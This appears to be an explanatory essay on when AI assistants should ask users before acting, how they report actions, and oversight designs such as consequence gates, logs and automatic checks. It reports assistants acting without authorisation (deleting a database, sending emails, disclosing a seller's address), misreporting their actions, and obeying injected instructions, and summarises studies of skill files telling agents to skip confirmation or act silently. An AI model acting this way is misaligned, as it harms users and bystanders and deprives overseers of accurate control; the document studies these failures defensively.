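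The model's quality still matters when oversight is understood in the broad sense. A false message such as "Yep, I'm here!" takes effect as soon as the buyer reads it, so a log or a later review comes too late. The maker has to build a model that makes fewer such claims, block them automatically, or have the assistant ask the user first.

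## When should the assistant stop and ask, and what should it report?

An assistant that asks before every step saves its user little work, but if it never asks, it makes decisions that belong to the user. Developers handle some cases in software, with fixed confirmation prompts before payments or deletions. In all other cases, the model has to recognize when to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how they want their models to behave in those cases.

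### What makers ask of their models

The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain of command also covers incomplete instructions. A model that carries out tasks should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects", which are changes the user didn't ask for, such as canceling an order to make room for a new one.

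In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) separates mistakes about the task from mistakes in carrying it out. An assistant makes the first kind if someone asks it to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files, or if it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask when appropriate. This test is useful because it applies to the action and not just to the request. "Clean up my desktop" is vague, but that does no harm if the assistant only lines up the icons.

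An example of the second kind of mistake is when an assistant understands the task but posts something false and damaging about a person. For this kind of mistake, OpenAI asks the model to limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says more about timing. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, it says Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question while it continues or making choices that are easy to reverse. It also says Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. The constitution also lists standards of a good professional that Claude should meet, including staying within what it has been authorized to do and being honest about what it did, what it didn't do and any mistakes it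 made.

The two companies largely agree, and both leave much to the model's judgment. Their documents also describe goals that a model may not meet. OpenAI had published rules of this kind long before an assistant running one of its models reportedly emptied Bruno Lemos's live database during a cleanup he had not asked for.

### Why asking more can protect less

Asking the user whenever it has any doubt can make an assistant less safe. Each question leaves the user less attention for the others, and people catch fewer dangerous requests after seeing many harmless ones.

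Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an assistant takes 50 steps a day, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. Five of the steps are serious, and a mistake in one would take ten hours to fix. A mistake in any of the other 45 would take five minutes.

If the assistant asks only about the five serious steps, the user reads carefully and catches half of the errors. That saves 30 minutes a day on average (5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 minutes). If the assistant asks about all 50 steps, the user pays less attention and catches only 15% of the errors. The questions about serious steps then save nine minutes and the other 45 save less than one, so the total time saved falls to about a third.

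The assumed drop from 50% to 15% is about as steep as the decline in refusals in Anthropic's test with a planted command, although that decline may have had other causes. With a smaller drop, asking about everything could catch more errors, but the user would still have to answer 50 questions.

An assistant that asks too little can lose the user's trust as well as make mistakes. The AI Incident Database records that Katie Jacobs Stanton disconnected the assistant Instinct from her email after an unauthorized action in August 2026 broke her trust. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* describes what is apparently the same case, in which the assistant sent an email without the user's agreement. Instinct's maker later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. Stanton gave up the convenience of an assistant in her inbox over an action she could have approved or refused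 in a few seconds.

### Clearing an inbox

Suppose Ruth, a piano teacher, comes back from two weeks away to 600 unread emails and tells her assistant, "Clear my inbox." She might want an empty inbox, or she might want people to get replies. The assistant should ask which she means before it starts, because the answer affects nearly everything it does next. When it asks, she says she wants both.

The rest of the errand involves steps of very different kinds:

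| Step | What the assistant should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label messages by sender and subject | Do it | Ruth can remove the labels, and nobody else is affected |
| Move 380 newsletters and advertisements to the archive | Do it and report it | She can move them back, but only if she knows where they went |
| Cancel three newsletters she hasn't opened for a year | Do it and report it | She can sign up again, but she may not notice that they have stopped coming |
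| Permanently delete 90 old messages with large attachments | Ask | She can't get them back |
| Agree to move a pupil's lesson to Tuesday | Ask | The pupil's family will change its plans because of the answer |
| Tell a school whether she will play at its spring concert | Ask | Her calendar shows that she is free, but not whether she wants to play |
| Send her pupils' phone numbers to a man who says he is organizing a recital | Ask | The numbers concern other people, and Ruth never requested this |

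Reversibility matters most for the steps that affect only Ruth. These steps can often be reversed only for a limited time. Many mail services, for example, empty the trash after 30 days. If the assistant moves messages to the trash and reports it the same evening, Ruth has about a month to object and recover them. If she doesn't read the report until six weeks later, the messages will already have been permanently deleted.

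Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. Suppose one email invites Ruth to rebook a dinner through Resy, a restaurant booking service. She can cancel a table, but according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. An assistant that considered only whether the booking could be cancelled would overlook the risk to her account.

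When a step affects other people, the assistant can often do most of the work without asking. It can write the reply about Tuesday and leave it as a draft, which Ruth can change or throw away. It doesn't need to ask before sending every message, even though sending can't be undone. If Ruth has told it to thank people for holiday greetings, it can send those replies without asking, because a slightly clumsy thank-you does no harm. It should ask before sending the reply about Tuesday because a family will rely on it.

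Doubt about what the user meant is the least reliable reason for asking, because a model that misreads a request can also misjudge whether the request is clear. When Muse merged two children with the same first name into one party guest, there is no sign that it treated the name as ambiguous. So it makes sense for an assistant to ask before serious, irreversible steps even when nothing seems uncertain, and to rely on doubt mainly for smaller ones.

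The assistant doesn't need to interrupt Ruth 14 times for 14 replies. It can show her all the drafts together, as long as the unusual ones stand out from the routine ones. If it only asked "Send these 14 replies?", she could miss the request for phone numbers. A better screen would put that request first and mention that the man who sent it has never written to her before. The assistant also has to ask Ruth herself. Ash, the assistant that asked twice before resetting its email, asked a woman who had no authority over the mailbox.

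### Reporting what happened

When an assistant acts without asking, whether or not it should have asked, its report may be the user's first chance to object. Annica Benning was able to get an unwanted dinner reservation canceled in time because Instinct had told her, "I went ahead and booked this," according to Mint. If it had said nothing, she might have found out from her card statement.

After clearing Ruth's inbox, the assistant should report what it changed and sent, what it left undone, which guesses it made, and how long she has to reverse each change. Too much detail can cause the same problem as too many questions, since Ruth won't read a list of 600 emails. The assistant should probably summarize the newsletters in one line, describe anything sent to another person individually, and link to the full log.

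Software can log each tool call as it happens, but the model writes the report afterwards and can get it wrong. For example, Ash reported that a secret email was gone when its owner could still see it. A maker can reduce this risk by having the software fill in facts from the log, such as how many messages the assistant deleted, and leaving the model to explain them.

A false report can do damage even when the action was harmless. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant for a receipt from an online shop, and the shop emails a one-time login code. The assistant finds the code in her inbox, enters it and downloads the receipt, but reports that it signed in with her saved password. Ruth gets the right receipt, but she doesn't learn that giving the assistant access to her email also gave it a way into every account that sends login codes there. She might be happy with that or she might disconnect her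 email, but she can't make that choice if the report is wrong. If the shop later asks who signed in and how, she will unknowingly give a false answer.

Summer Yue said publicly that OpenClaw, the assistant she was using, deleted emails, but Axios describes it deleting files from her Mac. A list of what the assistant had deleted, and when, would resolve the discrepancy.

### Shared instructions that tell assistants not to ask

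A model's behavior also depends on text that neither its maker nor its user wrote. Many assistants can load "skills", which are folders of reusable instructions for a type of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. When a task matches a skill's description, the software adds the instructions in the folder's main file, SKILL.md, to what the model reads. People share and copy these files widely, so a line that one person wrote for convenience can affect thousands of assistants.

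Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, looked in skill files for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to proceed without approval. They started with 3.8 million files from GitHub, about half of them exact copies, and kept 1.53 million distinct files in English. They searched these for 36 patterns of oversight-related wording, labeled 2,097 passages by hand with the help of a language model, and trained a program to classify the rest.

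About 88,000 of the files, or one in 17, contained at least one line that loosened oversight. Nearly three times as many contained a line that tightened it, for example by telling the assistant to wait for explicit approval. The table shows what the loosening lines covered in the hand-labeled sample:

| What the line tells the assistant to do | Share of loosening lines |
|---|---|
| Run commands with a setting that skips or overrides prompts | 34% |
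| Go ahead without asking for confirmation | 27% |
| Keep going without stopping | 16% |
| Skip a safeguard, such as an automatic test | 7% |
| Take a step automatically, such as saving finished work to the project | 6% |
| Act without telling the user | 5% |
| Other | 5% |

Most of this is fairly innocent. A typical line tells the assistant to answer "yes" automatically when it installs a software package, and Sanko and Tian describe such lines as conveniences rather than attacks. They also define "keep going" broadly enough to include an instruction not to stop at the first failed test.

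The larger problem is that 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally. An author may have written "don't ask" for a test project where nothing could go wrong, but the line still applies when someone else uses the skill on a live system. Files that run commands, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line as other files with a similar amount of language about oversight. They did not make up for this with more lines that tightened oversight.

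Among the most widely copied passages, the most common kind of loosening was letting the assistant act without telling the user, at 23%. An assistant that follows such a passage neither asks first nor reports afterward, so its user may have only a log that she has no reason to open.

The study measured what the files contain, not whether assistants obey them. An assistant might ignore a line that conflicts with its maker's rules, or the software might require approval whatever the file contains. The count is also rough. On passages the researchers set aside for testing, the program found 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged were loosening lines. The search patterns missed many other phrasings, such as "no approval needed", so the true number of files is probably higher. The files are also public ones from a site for programmers, and they may differ from whatever Ruth's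 assistant loads.

It is harder to say whose permission such a line represents. If Ruth installs a skill called "inbox cleaner" that contains the line "delete without confirmation", she chose the skill but probably never read the line. Some skill writers go further and add that using the skill counts as approval, which is in effect a standing permission written by a stranger. A sensible assistant would treat the file as advice on how to do the task and still ask Ruth about anything she would want to decide herself.

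Users can't easily find these lines with existing tools. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source security scanners, which caught between 15% and 46% of the loosening lines even with a language model's help. The scanners looked for malicious code, and a line telling an assistant not to ask doesn't contain any. Many of their warnings were about lines that protected the user, such as "do not auto-approve". When the researchers gave the same language model their definitions of loosening and tightening, it caught 61% of the loosening lines, with far fewer false alarms.

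### Can good judgment replace a human decision?

An assistant with excellent judgment can still leave an accountability gap. If Ruth's assistant accepts the move to Tuesday without asking her and turns down another parent who wanted the same hour, Ruth can only guess at the reason, even if she would have chosen Tuesday herself.

But an assistant with good judgment can preserve Ruth's chance to decide. If it leaves the reply as a draft and mentions that two families want the same hour, she can pick one and explain why. If it puts the old messages in the trash and tells her that evening, she can still decide to keep them. In both cases the assistant has done nearly all the work and left her a part small enough that she might do it.

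This answer has limits. A chance to decide does little good if Ruth never opens the drafts or reads the report. She also doesn't see the assistant's earlier decision about which steps to ask her about. If it wrongly treats the concert as a routine request, it won't ask her, and she won't know that it should have. She can correct that mistake only if the report mentions the assistant's reply, or if a limit outside the model stops the message before it goes out.

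## What arrangements keep a person answerable without approving every step?

A person can answer for an act she didn't approve beforehand, as a florist's manager answers for flowers she never saw leave the shop. But she must have made a decision closely enough related to the act to justify it, and she must be able to find out what happened. An assistant's maker can meet both conditions without asking the user to approve every step, though each way of doing so has its own weaknesses.

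### Approving a plan

If an assistant lists its steps before it starts, one approval can cover the whole task. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they at least consider the plans.

But an assistant may depart from its plan when a restaurant is full or a website breaks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records from real programming sessions: the plan the assistant stated, the log of what it did, and its final report. The paper measures divergence as the share of planned steps that the assistant did not carry out in the planned order. If an assistant planned five steps and carried out three of them in order, the divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

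Overall, the reports were no closer to the plan than to the actual work. But the further an assistant strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. So a user who approves a plan and later reads only the report may get the least help when the assistant has departed from the plan. The measure is rough, because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, and relies on an AI model to pick out the planned steps.

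Software can reduce this problem by comparing each action with the approved plan and asking again when an action falls outside the plan. In Nadia's errand, it would have asked again before moving the table booking from 6 to 7 p.m.

### How often should the user confirm?

On a long task, the user can also confirm the work partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where such checks save the most time.

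The research began with observations of eight people using existing assistants. When a result looked wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, checked each step until they found the first error, told the assistant how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said, in that case, "I'd rather do it myself."

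The model uses these quantities, which can differ from step to step:

- the chance that the assistant gets the step right
- the time the user needs to confirm the work so far
- the time to inspect a step when looking for an error
- the time to explain the correction
- the time the assistant needs to redo the step

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is:

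*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirming + P(no error) × *R*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [inspecting + correcting + redoing + *R*(*m* − 1)]

*R*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*, and the sum covers every step *m* between the two checks where the first error might occur. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the next check that gives the lowest total.

The study's shopping task shows the trade-off. The assistant adds eight items to a cart. It gets each item right 87.5% of the time, but all eight right only about 34% of the time. Redoing an item takes 20 seconds. If the second item is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the assistant has to redo that item and the six after it, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after the fourth item, the assistant redoes only three items, which takes 60 seconds. But if the first mistake is in the eighth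 item, the earlier check only adds time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated assistant as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Average completion time was 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment did not compare intermediate checks with approval of every step.

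The formula assumes that a user who confirms faulty work always notices the fault, but even the first eight participants failed to identify an existing error in five of their 40 runs. In the main experiment, six of every seven runs contained an error, so participants had good reason to keep looking. The test is therefore little help in predicting how carefully Tom will check invoices in his fourth month of seeing only correct ones.

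The model also counts only time. It would treat a wrong item in a cart and a message to the wrong person as equally bad if they took equally long to redo, although the message cannot be unsent. As the assistant improves, the schedule contains fewer checks, whatever the stakes. With 99% accuracy per item, all eight would be right about 92% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting more than time and requiring checks before high-stakes actions regardless of accuracy. For now, their schedule suits long, repetitive work that the assistant can redo.

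### A gate on the consequence

Most makers have their assistants ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. They then have to specify in the software which actions those are, and they can get this wrong. Annica Benning told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that Instinct sent her a link to approve the bikini it had selected, but that the order went through without her approval. If her explanation is right, the software required approval for credit card purchases but not for purchases made with store credit.

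An approval rule based on consequences would require the assistant to ask whenever the user is about to give up something of value or commit to doing so. It would cover store credit, which is still money to the person who loses it, as well as gift cards, loyalty points and a free trial that starts charging next month, without the maker having to foresee each one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules of this kind with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, and another had an AI model review them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something,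 and accessing private information.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points lower than under individual approval and 14.5 points lower than under automatic review. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133, and only 15 went through because of an "allow" rule.

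This counts against the view that fewer prompts make people more careful, since participants with rules saw about 11 prompts and those who approved every step saw 18. Perhaps people who write a rule feel they have already done the screening. The experiment can't confirm this, because the three designs differed in several ways. A simulated day with 18 prompts may also be too short for approval fatigue to develop.

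A system that asks for approval based on an action's consequences also has to recognize those consequences. Yan built a program that labels an assistant's tools by reading their descriptions. On 100 tools new to the program, it agreed with human reviewers about the main action 90% of the time. But it gives a tool the same label however the tool is used. It would label "complete checkout" as spending however the user pays, and "send message" as sending even when the message accepts an offer for a keyboard.

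### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Sometimes no single action reveals what the whole series will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to read invoices, write files and email the auditor, so each step passes and the auditor receives the full rows, which the user had prohibited.

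Something similar may have happened in the keyboard sale. According to NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026), Muse told Robb it had wrongly assumed that entering a pickup address and allowing automatic replies, taken together, gave it permission to send buyers the address.

Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen that assembles the history of the assistant's actions for the user. A separate program records what the assistant does, without relying on the assistant's own description. It links every new file to everything the assistant used to make it, so report.csv stays linked to the invoice rows even if it is renamed. The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also states the combined effect in one place, in this case that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would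 send it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement and then decide whether sending the file would break the restriction.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
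| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts added about eight percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. The new arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 on each of the last two screens.

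Checking a request with the consequence screen takes roughly twice as much effort as with the short description, but it raises the chance of catching an unsafe request from 45% to 76%. Under the checking rule, the extra effort is worthwhile before sending a client's records but not before archiving a newsletter. People would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests if these were rare instead of half the total.

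The recording program can block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, this cut the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. It also stopped a few legitimate tasks. When only part of the assistant's activity was visible to the program, Hossain and colleagues had it block anything it could not verify, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%. Visibility might often be this limited when an assistant works across a dozen companies' services.

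### Limits, expiry dates and undo

A spending limit works even when nobody is paying attention. A $500 limit would have stopped Heyneman's $30,000 booking in Davos but not Owen's $340 tickets to the wrong Portland. The limit caps a loss but doesn't show that the user wanted the purchase. The maker also has to define it carefully, because a limit on card payments would have missed the bikini, and a limit per purchase allows any number of small purchases.

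An expiring permission ends after a set time or when the errand is over. Permissions that don't expire tend to accumulate. Anthropic reported that in June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written a standing permission for commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If Robb's "Allow Always" had covered only one listing, he would have had a chance to reconsider it at the next, though this would not have saved the keyboard sale.

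Renewing permissions also means more prompts, which people may approve by habit. Ending access doesn't erase what an assistant has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an assistant with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" that data. There seems to be no published experiment on spending limits or expiring permissions for AI assistants, so the case for them is mainly that software can enforce them reliably.

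Delays give the user time to object. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that assistants prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and execution in stages whenever the task permits. A ten-minute hold on outgoing messages would help Ruth if she saw the draft in time, but would only slow her assistant down if she were teaching.

Undo has a different limit, because restoring a system doesn't reverse the consequences elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this "external impact" as a separate problem. Nadia's assistant can restore her calendar in a second, but a friend may already have hired a babysitter.

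Refunds can undo part of a bad purchase if the terms apply. Meta advertised a "return guarantee" for things Muse buys. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* found that the payment service's help page instead described a "refund guarantee" of up to £1,000. The page gave its limits in pounds and carried a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region, although Muse was then a US product.

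### Records, labels and named owners

When something goes wrong, the user needs to find out what the assistant did, and the assistant's own report is a poor substitute for a log. In a study of 5,851 programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. An AI model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were no more complete in sessions that a person later had to correct.

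A report can reasonably leave out details few users want, such as every file the assistant opened. Only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, or about one for every five sessions, so a report could mention every such action and still be short.

The log also has to record the actions themselves. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the assistant's activity list and what it had done. One list recorded a click on July 4 as a travel date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

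Few people will routinely read a log, even an accurate one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an assistant's changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the reasoning the assistant displayed, and one said that following it too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI". So a log is mainly useful once somebody has asked a question, which is also when accountability requires it.

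Labelling an assistant's messages lets recipients know to question them. Robb's buyer, Usman, brought his wife and daughter to the pickup and waited about 20 minutes. According to NTV, he later told the Guardian that he had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* describes the label Robb proposed, "Sent By Muse", which would have given Usman a reason to doubt the message "Yep, I'm here!"

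A label saying that an AI wrote a message doesn't show whether the user knows about the message, and people may stop noticing labels once half their messages carry one. Users might also treat a labeled promise as one they needn't keep. A more useful label would include a way to reach the user, such as "Written by Matt's AI assistant. Reply HUMAN to ask him."

MJ Rathbun had no known owner. A named owner would have given Shambaugh someone to question, and the site hosting the project could have kept the name private unless someone made a serious complaint. In a shared workplace, naming an owner also makes clear whom the assistant should ask. Ash should have asked Chris, not Natalie, before resetting its email.

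The owner needs access to the log and the power to change or stop the assistant. Otherwise, the arrangement only determines in advance who will be the next moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't control. An owner with those powers may still fail to use them. Ryan Hildebrand, the chief innovation officer of a Connecticut bank, told American Banker that he worries less about the assistants than about managers "outsourcing judgement they are accountable for".

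### Restoring attention

Companies can also try to make reviewers more attentive. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors in an AI's output, recording whether reviewers notice, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests rotating reviews among teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes others missed.

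These suggestions are sensible, but the article reports no measured effects for any of them. The nearest evidence on planted errors comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that programmers fixed more silent defects after learning which of their earlier solutions had failed, although one success may have been enough to make some of them relax again. Planted errors would therefore probably need to be repeated, with feedback each time. Rotation brings in someone who hasn't yet learned to trust the system but also doesn't know what a normal invoice looks like.

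At home, Tom has nobody to rotate with. His assistant's maker could occasionally show him a fake invoice, block the payment if he approved it, and explain what he had missed. He might find this useful, or switch to an assistant that doesn't test him.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and two coauthors compared designs that forced people to think, including one that made them decide first, with designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them.

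With an assistant, judging first could mean that Tom types what he expects the plumber to charge before he sees the bill. He might tolerate that once a month for a large or unusual payment, but not 200 times. It also wouldn't reveal a forged invoice for the right amount.

### When only software approves

Makers of AI assistants are increasingly using software to check the assistants' actions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action, unless the user had set a different default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. If the program repeatedly blocks actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

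The program caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. Anthropic also describes a case from its own offices in which an employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the program detected the mismatch.

If a program that approves actions automatically wrongly lets one through, the user can explain only that he left the default setting on. Someone at the program's maker decided what kinds of action it should block but knew nothing about this one. Neither person judged the particular action, so automatic approval leaves the accountability gap open even when it prevents harm. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticizes commercial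 assistants for offering AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users can't always control these checks, and the survey finds their transparency and accountability low.

It seems fair for the maker to answer for the automatic check, since only the maker can find out why it failed and change it. That would require a log that labels these approvals "approved by automatic check" instead of just "approved", a reason the user can look up, and published figures on how often the check misses something. The user would still be answerable for relying on the check where the maker had advised against it, as Anthropic does for high-stakes changes to live systems.

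Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers complete about 25% more code changes, which someone has to review. Reviewers may look less closely if they assume that the program has removed everything dangerous, but it was not built to detect safe changes that nobody wanted. No one seems to have measured this effect yet.

The maker's own engineers could also become complacent about a check that rarely fails. Planted errors are a more practical remedy for them than for Tom, because they can feed the program dangerous requests all day without carrying any out or interrupting anyone.

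### The keyboard sale with three questions

After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to another, and it accepted the rule, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. He also told it to stop sharing his address. When he had friends test this, Muse sent the address to five people, according to his account in NTV. An instruction in a chat works only if the model follows it, so a safer design would build the important confirmation requests into the software.

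Three would be enough for this sale:

| When | What Robb sees | If he doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| He lists the keyboard | "What is the lowest price I can accept?" | Muse answers questions from buyers but accepts no offers |
| Usman makes an offer and wants to come that evening | "Sell to Usman at this price? He would get your home address and come between 8 and 10 tonight." | Muse tells Usman that Robb hasn't confirmed, and does not send the address |
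| Usman writes that he has arrived | "Usman is outside. Are you home?" | After two minutes, Muse tells Usman that it is an AI assistant and can't reach Robb |

Muse could still reply that the keyboard was available, describe its condition and reject offers below the minimum without asking Robb. The software would have to enforce that minimum, because Muse apparently went below the one Robb had set on another listing.

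The second question matters most. It combines the price, the address and the visit, which Robb had thought of as separate, and he sees it while he can still refuse all three. If Usman later asked why Robb had accepted his offer, Robb could give a reason. The third question asks for a fact that only Robb knows, and no earlier permission could supply it.

Robb might still tap "yes" without reading, but that seems less likely when the prompt mentions a stranger coming to his home tonight, at least for someone who sells a few things a year. A dealer with 40 listings would see the second question so often that he might do better to set fixed pickup hours at a shop. If Robb missed the question, he might lose a sale, but Usman's family would not have driven half an hour to an empty apartment.
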